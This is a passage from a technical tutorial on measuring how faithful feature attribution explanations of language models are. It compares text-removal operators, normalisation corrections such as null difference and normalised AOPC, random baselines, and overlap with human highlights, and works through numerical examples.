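| How well does the model perform, and with how many labels? | F1 of 0.97, two labels | F1 of 0.96, three labels |
| Which measure will better separate complete from partial explanations? | comprehensiveness, with all repeated evidence removed together | sufficiency, with enough context for the words to make sense |

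## Choosing how to remove text

The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the model's output on an input without certain words, but they don't specify how to remove those words. Researchers have to choose a *removal operator*, the rule that turns the original input into the altered one. For example, deleting "man waits for" from the invented hypothesis "The man waits for his sister" leaves "The his sister". Replacing each of those words with a mask token preserves the length but leaves three blanks. A second language model might fill the blanks to produce "The boy walked past his sister", which is fluent but makes a new claim.

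| Operator | Length and grammar | Cost and access | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the words | shorter, often ungrammatical; later words move up | one run of the model; needs no internal access | any model, especially when removing whole sentences |
| Insert a mask or padding token | same length, with gaps | one run; the model must have such a token | BERT and similar models, which met mask tokens in pretraining |
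| Block attention to the words | same length and positions, with gaps | one run; needs internal access | transformers with open weights |
| Insert text from another model | similar length, usually fluent | a second model, sometimes many samples | models available only through an API; short texts where gaps would do most damage |
| Mask embeddings at random | same length, but no longer readable text | several runs to average; needs internal access | attributions with graded scores, including for generated text |
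| Train the model on inputs with gaps | depends on the operator used in training | a training run | classifiers that the researcher is training anyway |

Many implementations replace text with a substitute token instead of deleting it because this keeps the length or tokenization stable, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But not every model has a suitable token. GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-sequence token, which is hardly neutral in the middle of a sentence. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids the problem by changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to the removed token. The other tokens keep their positions, and the text does not need to be retokenized.

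### The out-of-distribution objection

Removing text can lower a model's confidence because the model has lost evidence, or because the altered input is so unlike its training data that its output is unreliable. In the best-known demonstration, from image classification, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*). The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task.

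Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), makes this comparison for attribution methods. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and train a new classifier from scratch, five times for each setting. Accuracy should fall faster when the attribution is better. Three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Only two variants that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat it.

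Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features without retraining, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

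The masking-and-retraining test that Madsen and colleagues ran on text follows the same principle. Its main weakness is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose a sentiment classifier relies entirely on ratings such as "8/10" in the review text. An attribution that points to the ratings is faithful, but a new classifier trained without them can learn from the adjectives and do just as well, so ROAR would give the attribution a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable, but the result is still ambiguous when accuracy holds up. ROAR also takes a lot of computation (Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets) and cannot score an individual explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that it has a persistent bias related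 to how blurry an attribution is.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the drop, but that the drop can reflect things other than what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an explanation to show. In their example, a researcher trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then tests it by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. That output mostly reflects the random starting weights and the training settings.

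### Comparing operators on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues tested which operators cause the least disruption by training ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and the sentiment dataset SST-2. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Because every operator removed the same tokens, the researchers attribute differences between operators to how unfamiliar the altered inputs were.

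Replacing text with mask tokens and blocking attention to it worked best. On SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa, and replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using mask tokens for BERT. Averaging the model's predictions over replacements written by another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator, although it is the only one of the five that gives the classifier complete text.

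Accuracy is an imperfect proxy here. A mask token shows the model where a word is missing, which deletion does not, so part of masking's advantage may come from this extra information. Fluent replacements can introduce false evidence. If the gap in "The film was ___" becomes "terrible", the classifier ought to change its answer. A good language model may also guess the missing word and restore the evidence that was removed. *Double Trouble* (2021) warns against explaining text classifiers with replacements from masked language models.

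### Training the model to handle gaps

Hase and colleagues make altered inputs familiar to the model through *Counterfactual Training*. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, so the model learns how strongly the remaining words support each label. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing words. The differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

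The explanation scores changed a lot. On SNLI, LIME's lead in sufficiency over Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, shrank from 24 points to 6. LIME also rose from seventh to fourth of the eight methods, while the order for comprehensiveness stayed nearly the same. The larger change in the sufficiency ranking fits the objection, because the sufficiency test removed at least half of the text and the comprehensiveness test removed at most half. Most comprehensiveness scores fell, one of them by 24 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get when strange inputs can push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. However, the two kinds of training produce different models. Edin and colleagues list this study among eleven whose comparisons across models may mislead because the best possible score differs between models.

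*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports similar benefits. With ordinary fine-tuning, models did worse on fully masked text than if they had always chosen the most common label. Fine-tuning on a mixture of masked and unmasked text fixed this without reducing normal performance, although training took longer and was unstable on two reasoning tasks.

Unlike ROAR, this approach lets researchers test the same model they use for the task. It is only a partial answer, because they must choose the training method in advance. If a company has already deployed a classifier, researchers who train a second one with masked inputs are again explaining a different model. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) makes the same objection to fine-tuning generative models to handle missing context.

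An alternative that takes less compute leaves the model unchanged and corrects only its outputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fit a small linear correction to the model's raw class scores, training it to recover from an altered input the answer that the model gave on the original. This requires access to the class scores but not the weights. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS", and recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing words. Their evidence that it improves LIME and SHAP explanations comes from brain scans, so its value for explanations of text is less certain.

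### Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion and masking treat all the tokens in a rationale alike, even if one has an attribution score of 0.9 and another 0.2. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use the scores to decide how much of each token to remove. Their method also doesn't require choosing a rationale length.

Zhao and Aletras randomly set some of the numbers in each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. If a token has an importance score s between 0 and 1, they keep each number with probability s when they test sufficiency and with probability 1 − s when they test comprehensiveness. Important tokens therefore stay mostly intact in the sufficiency test and lose most of their content in the comprehensiveness test.

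The original version records the drop in the probability of the predicted label, counts any increase as zero, and divides by the drop for an input made entirely of zeros. For generated text, Zhao and Shan found that the probability of one particular word was too sensitive. It often fell to almost nothing after any disturbance, so the drop was about the same whichever tokens they had disturbed. They instead compare the probabilities of all the words in the vocabulary using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

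H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√p<sub>i</sub> − √q<sub>i</sub>)²

Here p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities of word i before and after the change. Write H<sub>keep</sub> for the distance when important tokens tend to stay, H<sub>remove</sub> for the distance when they tend to go, and H<sub>0</sub> for the distance with an all-zero input. Then:

soft sufficiency = max(0, H<sub>0</sub> − H<sub>keep</sub>) / H<sub>0</sub>

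soft comprehensiveness = H<sub>remove</sub> / H<sub>0</sub>

Higher scores are better for both metrics, so soft sufficiency is the reverse of ERASER's sufficiency, where lower is better. For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan calculate the scores at every fifth generated token and average them. They then report the logarithm of the ratio of each score to that of a random attribution, so a value below zero is worse than random.

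In an invented example of the calculation, a model reads "capital of Japan" and predicts the next word, and an attribution gives "Japan" a score of 1, "capital" 0.5 and "of" 0. To keep the arithmetic short, we keep or zero whole embeddings, as Huang and Chan (2026) do in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, and treat all next words other than "Tokyo" as a single outcome.

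| Embeddings kept | Probability of "Tokyo" | Probability of another word | Distance from full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "capital" and "Japan" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "Japan" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| "capital" and "of" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| "of" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| none | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

In the sufficiency test, "Japan" is always kept, "of" is always removed, and "capital" is kept half the time. The average distance is (0.10 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.21, so soft sufficiency is (0.63 − 0.21) / 0.63 = 0.66. In the comprehensiveness test, "of" is always kept, "Japan" is always removed, and "capital" is kept half the time. The average distance is 0.59, so soft comprehensiveness is 0.59 / 0.63 = 0.93. Swapping the scores of "Japan" and "of" would lower soft sufficiency to 0.07 and soft comprehensiveness to 0.34. Giving all three tokens a score of 1 would produce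 a perfect 1 on both measures, an extreme case of the bias towards dense attributions that Huang and Chan identify.

Zhao and Aletras tested how often each metric scored a real attribution better than a random one. Across four classification and reading tasks, the rate was 52.9% for soft comprehensiveness and 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the rates were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions are better, but guessing would achieve about 50%, so this is weak evidence that either kind can identify a faithful explanation. Adding noise to the embeddings or disturbing the attention scores worked less well than random masking.

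Soft masking also produces out-of-distribution inputs, since no real sentence has half-erased embeddings. Huang and Chan found a clear sign of this with a corrected version of the scores. For one of their two models on BoolQ, all nine attributions they tested, including a random one, had summary comprehensiveness scores above 1.5. A score above 1 means that partial masking changed the output more than replacing the whole input with zeros did.

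### Do rankings survive a change of operator?

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they are trained to predict the next token from the preceding ones. The advice to use mask tokens comes from work with BERT and RoBERTa and doesn't apply well to them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared operators on two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one trained to follow instructions. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range of results on SST-2 across three attribution methods used to choose which tokens to remove.

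| Operator | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned | Out-of-distribution, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| zero attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| new text from two Pythia models | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |
| new text from GPT-J | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |

For the instruction-following model, mask tokens are among the worst choices and new text is by far the best. Fine-tuning appears to solve the problem, since the rate is near zero even for sentences full of mask tokens, but this may also mean that the measure no longer works after fine-tuning.

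Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then used the new text to compare attribution methods. They mask the 10% of tokens that a method ranks highest and have a second model fill the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The best method changes the answer by replacing the fewest tokens. For the fine-tuned model on SST-2, simple gradients required replacing about a third of the tokens, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, required around 45%, about the same as random choice.

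The ranking of attribution methods was consistent whichever model wrote the new text, but it differed significantly under the other operators. This doesn't prove that the fluent version is correct. Its editor is meant to reverse the answer, so the test measures how much influence a position could have with different words in it. Deletion comes closer to measuring what the original words contributed.

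Studies of newer models also suggest that an attribution method may gain an advantage when it alters inputs in much the same way as the test does. Huang and Chan's attribution method had the best average on their corrected soft comprehensiveness for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they warn that it may be less suited to tests that delete whole tokens in order of importance. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens by adding a small amount of noise to their embeddings. This method had the highest average on three tasks across six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but the soft scores used to evaluate it also disturb embeddings.

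A claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another therefore needs support from tests with at least two removal operators. Deletion and fluent replacement are a useful pair for a decoder-only model because they have different faults. If the two disagree, the researcher can report a result for each operator but not a general ranking.

### Choosing the size of the unit

Researchers must also decide whether to remove tokens, phrases, sentences or paragraphs. The unit should be just large enough to contain a whole piece of evidence. Single tokens are often too small because many are only fragments of words. In one of their tests, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add up the scores of these fragments to get a score for each word.

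Removing single words suits tasks such as sentiment analysis, where "great" can be evidence by itself, but some phrases need to be removed whole. Huang and Chan give the example of a negative film review containing "very little positive". Deleting only "little" leaves "very positive", so the removal creates evidence for the opposite label.

Sentences suit tasks such as fact-checking and reading comprehension, where a statement has to be complete to count as evidence. Deleting a whole sentence is much safer than deleting part of one, and there are far fewer units to test. The result can't show which part of a sentence mattered, but a summarisation test, for example, can split the most important sentences into phrases afterwards. For long reports, the right unit may be a paragraph or a group of passages that repeat the same fact.

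If the input includes a separate question or claim, researchers can keep it intact and remove units only from the rest of the text, as Hase and colleagues did when they tested BoolQ, FEVER, MultiRC and Evidence Inference.

Changing the unit also requires new cut-offs. In a ten-sentence review, two of ERASER's five cut-offs (1% and 5%) remove nothing if the software rounds down, which pulls the average comprehensiveness towards zero. Removing one, two and three sentences instead avoids this.

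## Making removal scores comparable across tasks, models and methods

Explanations with a comprehensiveness of 0.30 on one dataset are not necessarily more faithful than explanations with 0.20 on another. The gap may come from the model's default label, the number of words the model relies on, or the amount of text the test removed. Four corrections deal with these causes, and which ones are needed depends on what is being compared.

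| Comparison | Corrections that matter |
|---|---|
| attribution methods, on one model and dataset | random order; equal amounts of removed text |
| labels, on one model and dataset | empty input; random order for each label |
| models, on one dataset | attainable limits, or at least the empty input; random order |
| datasets or tasks | all four |

### The empty input

The null difference is the gap between the model's confidence on the full input and on an empty one. Carton and colleagues use it as the unit in which to measure the other scores. Converted to ERASER's version of sufficiency, where lower is better, their formulas are:

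normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

For both normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness, any rise in confidence counts as a drop of zero, and the result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for raw sufficiency.

Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 0.95, and removing the rationale lowers it to 0.65, giving a raw comprehensiveness of 0.30. If the model's confidence in the same answer is 0.60 on an empty input, the null difference is 0.35 and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86, so the rationale accounts for most of what the text contributed. If confidence on the empty input is only 0.10, the null difference is 0.85 and the normalised score is 0.35. But a small null difference makes sufficiency look worse. A raw sufficiency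 of 0.10 becomes 0.71 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

This correction explains a puzzling result in WikiAttack, where the nearly empty highlights in harmless comments had better raw sufficiency than the highlights in actual attacks. After normalisation, the highlights in harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input. A completely empty rationale scores zero on both normalised measures if the null difference is above zero.

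Normalisation also puts the two measures on the same scale. Carton and colleagues then found that human highlights were generally less comprehensive in tasks with a single text than in tasks that combine a document with a query. This would be expected if evidence is redundant in single-text tasks and dependent in document-query tasks.

For one example and one model, normalisation divides both explanations' scores by the same number, so it can't change which one scores higher (unless both reach the limit of 1). But it can change which method has the higher average across examples, because it gives more weight to examples where the text made little difference to the model. With two examples whose null differences are 0.35 and 0.85, method A might have raw comprehensiveness scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and method B scores of 0.10 and 0.35. B then has the higher raw average (0.225 against 0.20),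 but A has the higher normalised average (0.49 against 0.35).

Dividing by the null difference makes scores unstable when that difference is tiny. If confidence is 0.95 on the full text and 0.93 on an empty one, any explanation whose removal lowers confidence by 0.02 gets a perfect score. *Query Circuits* (2025), which searches for the parts of a network responsible for a particular answer, reports a real case. On one multiple-choice question, the model's performance score was −0.04, against −0.16 on an altered question that served as the baseline. The selected part of the network scored 0.10, which became 2.15 on a scale where 1 means a match with the full model. Capping scores at 1 would hide such cases without fixing them. It is safer to set a minimum null difference in advance and report how many examples fall below it, or to divide the average drop by the average null difference.

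Researchers also have to define an "empty" input. Carton and colleagues delete all the words, while Zhao and Aletras set all the embeddings to zero. For a task with a separate question, the equivalent is to keep the question and remove the passage. These baselines can produce different null differences, so a normalised score means little unless the paper specifies its baseline.

Even normalised scores depend on the particular model. When Carton and colleagues tracked RoBERTa during training, its accuracy settled after one pass through the data, but the normalised scores of the same human highlights kept changing. On MultiRC, the highlights' comprehensiveness score was not highest when the model was most accurate.

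### Random order

The second correction is to score random rankings and report the result beside every other score. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents with both text and images, computes the area over the perturbation curve for three removal orders: most important features first, least important first, and random, with the random score averaged over several permutations. A useful attribution should score clearly above random order when the most important features are removed first and clearly below it when the least important are removed first.

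In ERASER's original results, LIME improved on the sufficiency of random order by about the same amount on FEVER (0.108) and e-SNLI (0.098), even though its raw score was far better on FEVER (0.014) than on e-SNLI (0.389). Almost all of the difference between the raw scores also appears with random order.

A fair random baseline should match the real explanation in everything except the choice of text. An attribution that selects eight words should be compared with eight random words, and one that selects whole sentences with random whole sentences. A single random draw is noisy, especially on short texts, where it can include the decisive word by chance. Researchers should therefore average the scores of several draws for each example and compare that average with the real explanation's score on the same example.

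### The highest and lowest attainable scores

A lead over random order still depends on how much room the model leaves for one. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with the two additive models mentioned earlier:

f<sub>1</sub> = 0.2x<sub>1</sub> + 0.3x<sub>2</sub> + 0.1x<sub>3</sub> + 0.4x<sub>4</sub>

f<sub>2</sub> = 0.1x<sub>2</sub> + 0.7x<sub>3</sub> + 0.2x<sub>4</sub>

The weights are the correct attributions, and the table shows how far the output falls as we remove features in order of weight.

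| Model | Removed first | Fall after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| f<sub>1</sub> | most important (comprehensiveness) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.75 |
| f<sub>2</sub> | most important (comprehensiveness) | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| f<sub>1</sub> | least important (sufficiency) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 0.50 |
| f<sub>2</sub> | least important (sufficiency) | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 0.35 |

The gap between these two perfect explanations remains after either of the first two corrections. The null difference is 1 for both models, so dividing by it leaves the scores unchanged. Random order scores 0.625 on both models, since each removal lowers the output by a quarter on average, so the perfect explanation beats random order by 0.125 on f<sub>1</sub> and by 0.275 on f<sub>2</sub>.

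Edin and colleagues' solution, *normalised AOPC*, places each score between the lowest and highest that any order of removal could achieve for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The equation printed in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give a perfect explanation a comprehensiveness of 0. Their algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as here. A perfect explanation now has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 on both models. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.75 becomes 1 for f<sub>1</sub> and (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.73 for f<sub>2</sub>.

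Dividing all the drops by the null difference first would not change this result, because the factor cancels out. Normalised AOPC thus already includes the first correction, which can be used as a substitute for it and needs only one extra run of the model. Normalised AOPC still needs the random baseline, because random order scores 0.50 on f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>, but 0.33 on the earlier "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model. A score of 0.6 would be well above chance on the "or" model but below chance on the "and" model.

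#### Finding the limits

The exact method tries every order in which the features could be removed. N features have N! orders, or about 479 million for 12 words, so Edin and colleagues used it only on texts of up to 12 features. Those 12 words produce only 4,096 different altered texts, so storing the model's output for each one would avoid most of the computation. This makes exact limits practical when the units are sentences, since a ten-sentence review has only 1,024 possible subsets.

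For longer inputs, they use *beam search*, which builds removal orders one feature at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining feature as the next removal and keeps the best B partial orders, where B is the beam size. They run one search for the highest score and another for the lowest, and use the results as the limits. To choose B, they start at 1 and double it until the limits stay nearly the same twice in a row. If the beam is too small, the search may miss the true limits, and a good explanation can then score above 1.

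The amount of computation grows with B × N². At a beam size of 5, BERT took about a minute to process a 100-feature text on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. A thousand texts of that longer length would take about a week on one processor. Edin and colleagues state that computation also rises in proportion to model size, so a model with 8 billion parameters would take more than an hour on the 100-feature text.

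AG-News needed a beam of 1,000 instead of the usual 5, even though its texts were shorter than Yelp's. For a text of the same length, that means 200 times as many runs. Researchers can, however, reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and examples, as long as they keep the same removal operator and cut-offs.

#### What normalising changed

Edin and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on twelve models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

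They then measured how well the rankings before and after normalisation agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
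| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of models often changed, but the rankings of attribution methods within a model mostly stayed the same. This pattern was less clear on SNLI, where the sufficiency ranking of models did not change and the comprehensiveness ranking of methods changed more than on any other dataset. Only three of the models were trained on SNLI and three on AG-News, so the model rankings for these datasets are coarse.

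Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores whenever a study compares models, even two copies of the same architecture trained from different random starting points. Their advice also applies to the comparison of full and pruned language models in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, because removing layers may change how many words a model relies on. They consider the extra computation unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model, but acknowledge that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

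Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB but 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Every method did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that this model combines words in ways that violate the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as the assumption that each word contributes independently. If so, a faithfulness score should reveal this difference.

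Switching to another measure may not avoid the problem of limits. Some tests count how many words must be removed before the model changes its answer, but that number will also be lower for a model that relies on few words. Another test, sensitivity-n, requires the attribution scores of a set of features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed together. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, no attribution can meet this requirement both for each feature alone and for the pair. Removing one feature has no effect, so each score would have to be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so the two scores would have to add up to 1.

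### Equal amounts of removed text

Removing more text usually changes the output more, so comparing two explanations requires removing the same amount of text for each. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that scores can't be compared across datasets when the number of removed words depends on the dataset, as it does in the version of ERASER's test based on the length of human highlights. Averaging over fixed percentages helps, but the same percentage can still cover different shares of the evidence. People typically highlight 11% of the words in a film review and 25% of those in an e-SNLI pair, so the top 20% of words can include all the highlighted words in the review but not in the pair.

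To be comparable, removal scores must also measure the output on the same scale. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies the usual formulas to the logarithm of the answer's probability. On that scale, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.65 counts as 0.38 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 counts as 2.30, although the second is a much smaller change in probability.

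#### Soft scores with a fixed share of the input

Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't use a chosen cut-off, so the amount of removed text is less obvious. In the version that Huang and Chan use, the sufficiency test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score. The expected number of kept tokens is therefore the sum of the scores, so a method that assigns higher scores keeps more text. Their results for Llama on IMDb film reviews show how large this effect is.

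| Attribution | Expected number of words kept | Raw soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| five gradient methods | 18–21 | 0.086–0.091 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| random | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing blanks out one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Random scores kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods and beat all of them. The sufficiency scores follow the number of words kept almost perfectly, so we can learn little from the raw comparison about which method found the right words.

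Huang and Chan's correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average of the new scores equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ s<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> = π

Here m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first would keep 1.6 tokens on average and the second 3. To keep one token on average (π = 0.25), the first method needs an α of about 2, which turns its scores into 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The second needs about 5.8, which gives 0.54, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.05. Each method still ranks the tokens in the same order, but both now keep the same expected amount of text.

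They repeat this for π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with three random maskings each time, and use the area under the curve as the summary score. In the comprehensiveness test, π is the expected share of the input removed rather than kept. On these curves, high sufficiency at a small π means that the method picks out a compact set of words that support the output, while high comprehensiveness at every π suggests that it covers the evidence broadly.

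#### Results after the correction

Huang and Chan used three classification datasets (IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ) and two text generation datasets (TellMeWhy, which contains questions about why things happen in a story, and WikiBio, where the model continues a biography). The table compares corrected comprehensiveness for random scores and four gradient methods (DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients). For the two smaller models, it shows a variant that computes the attention weights on the original text and reuses them on the altered text, so any change in the output comes mainly from the content of the masked tokens rather than from shifts in the model's attention.

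| Dataset | Llama-3.1-70B, random | Llama-3.1-70B, gradient | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attention, random | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed attention, gradient | Mistral-7B, fixed attention, random | Mistral-7B, fixed attention, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.182 | 0.161–0.185 | 0.309 | 0.309–0.318 | 0.356 | 0.404–0.411 |
| SST2 | 0.308 | 0.262–0.312 | 0.504 | 0.501–0.524 | 1.031 | 0.728–0.891 |
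| BoolQ | 0.496 | 0.462–0.489 | 0.691 | 0.644–0.704 | 0.460 | 0.475–0.517 |
| TellMeWhy | 0.383 | 0.351–0.420 | 0.397 | 0.527–0.572 | 0.678 | 0.766–0.798 |
| WikiBio | 0.514 | 0.498–0.571 | 0.428 | 0.511–0.543 | 0.485 | 0.582–0.616 |

On SST2, random scores beat three of the four gradient methods for the 70B Llama model, came close to all four for the 8B model and clearly beat all four for Mistral. The gradient methods did better on the two generation datasets, where most of them beat random scores for the 70B model and all of them did for the two smaller models.

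Corrected sufficiency separates the methods from chance more reliably. With fixed attention, all four gradient methods beat random scores on all five datasets for both smaller models. The same was true of the 70B model without fixed attention, except on IMDb, where only Integrated Gradients (0.745) beat random scores (0.707).

Soft masking does not fully explain the poor comprehensiveness results on SST2. Huang and Chan also deleted words in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. Random order scored 0.287 on the 8B Llama model, within the gradient methods' range of 0.274–0.306, and the result for Mistral was similar. When they added words back in order of importance, every gradient method beat random order on all three classification datasets for both models. Redundant evidence could explain this pattern, because a few well-chosen words would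 restore the answer, but deleting them would leave others that support it.

Without fixed attention, the corrected scores for the two smaller models are less settled. In an earlier version of the paper, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness on SST2 for both models (0.318 for Llama and 0.560 for Mistral), and for Mistral they beat every method on all five datasets. Even after correction, they also beat the gradient methods on sufficiency for Llama on IMDb (0.557 versus at most 0.420), so unequal amounts of text could not fully explain their lead in the raw scores.

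Grad-ELLM's lead in average comprehensiveness comes from the later version. In that version, Huang and Chan choose the number of layers the method uses for each dataset and model, based on the same scores they report. This favours their method, and a fairer comparison would choose the number of layers using separate examples.

#### Explanations of different types

Budgets can also differ because explanations take different forms. For a claim and a piece of evidence, one method may highlight single tokens, another pairs of tokens (one from each text), and a third pairs of longer spans. Removing each method's most important item deletes one token for the first method, two for the second and usually more for the third.

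Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, set the token budget separately for each example. They count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, then add single tokens or token pairs in order of importance until those explanations cover the same number. For instance, if the top three span pairs contain nine distinct tokens, the token explanation consists of the nine highest-ranked tokens. They also built a baseline for each explanation type from random tokens, token pairs or span pairs. Each baseline matches the average number of tokens across the dataset. Matching each example would be stricter, particularly where text length varies a lot.

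Sun and colleagues tested BERT and BART, another language model of similar size, on SNLI and FEVER with three attribution methods, giving twelve comparisons between the explanation types. They scored explanations by whether the model's answer changed, not by how far its confidence fell. Single tokens were the most comprehensive in seven comparisons and token pairs in the other five, while span pairs were the most sufficient in seven. The researchers attribute this to the coherence of spans, which preserve meaningful phrases but also include words the model does not need.

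Token pairs based on Integrated Gradients mostly had lower comprehensiveness than their random baseline. On FEVER, single tokens consistently beat random choice on sufficiency, but neither kind of pair did so reliably. Ranking the three types by sufficiency alone would have hidden this.

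## Measuring plausibility by overlap with human highlights

Overlap scores can be no better than the human highlights used as a reference. Anyone using token F1, IOU F1 or AUPRC on a new task should therefore examine the highlights before comparing explanations with them.

### What the task and the instructions must provide

Overlap with human highlights can measure plausibility only when the evidence is in the input. In one e-SNLI pair that Wiegreffe and colleagues discuss, the premise describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The pair is neutral because the woman need not be the child's mother. An annotator can highlight "mother" and "daughter", but neither sentence states that reason. For some tasks, such as detecting deception or predicting whether someone will reoffend, Wiegreffe and Marasović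 doubt that people can give good explanations even after intensive training.

Annotators also need to know whether to mark all the evidence for a label or just enough to justify it. Instructions have asked for words that are "essential", "useful" or "relevant", which can produce different highlights. It is hard to tell afterwards how much of the evidence annotators marked. For example, DeYoung and colleagues treated the FEVER highlights as more or less complete, while Carton and colleagues expected them to be incomplete. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend publishing the exact instructions, and collecting complete highlights if the explanations are supposed to be complete.

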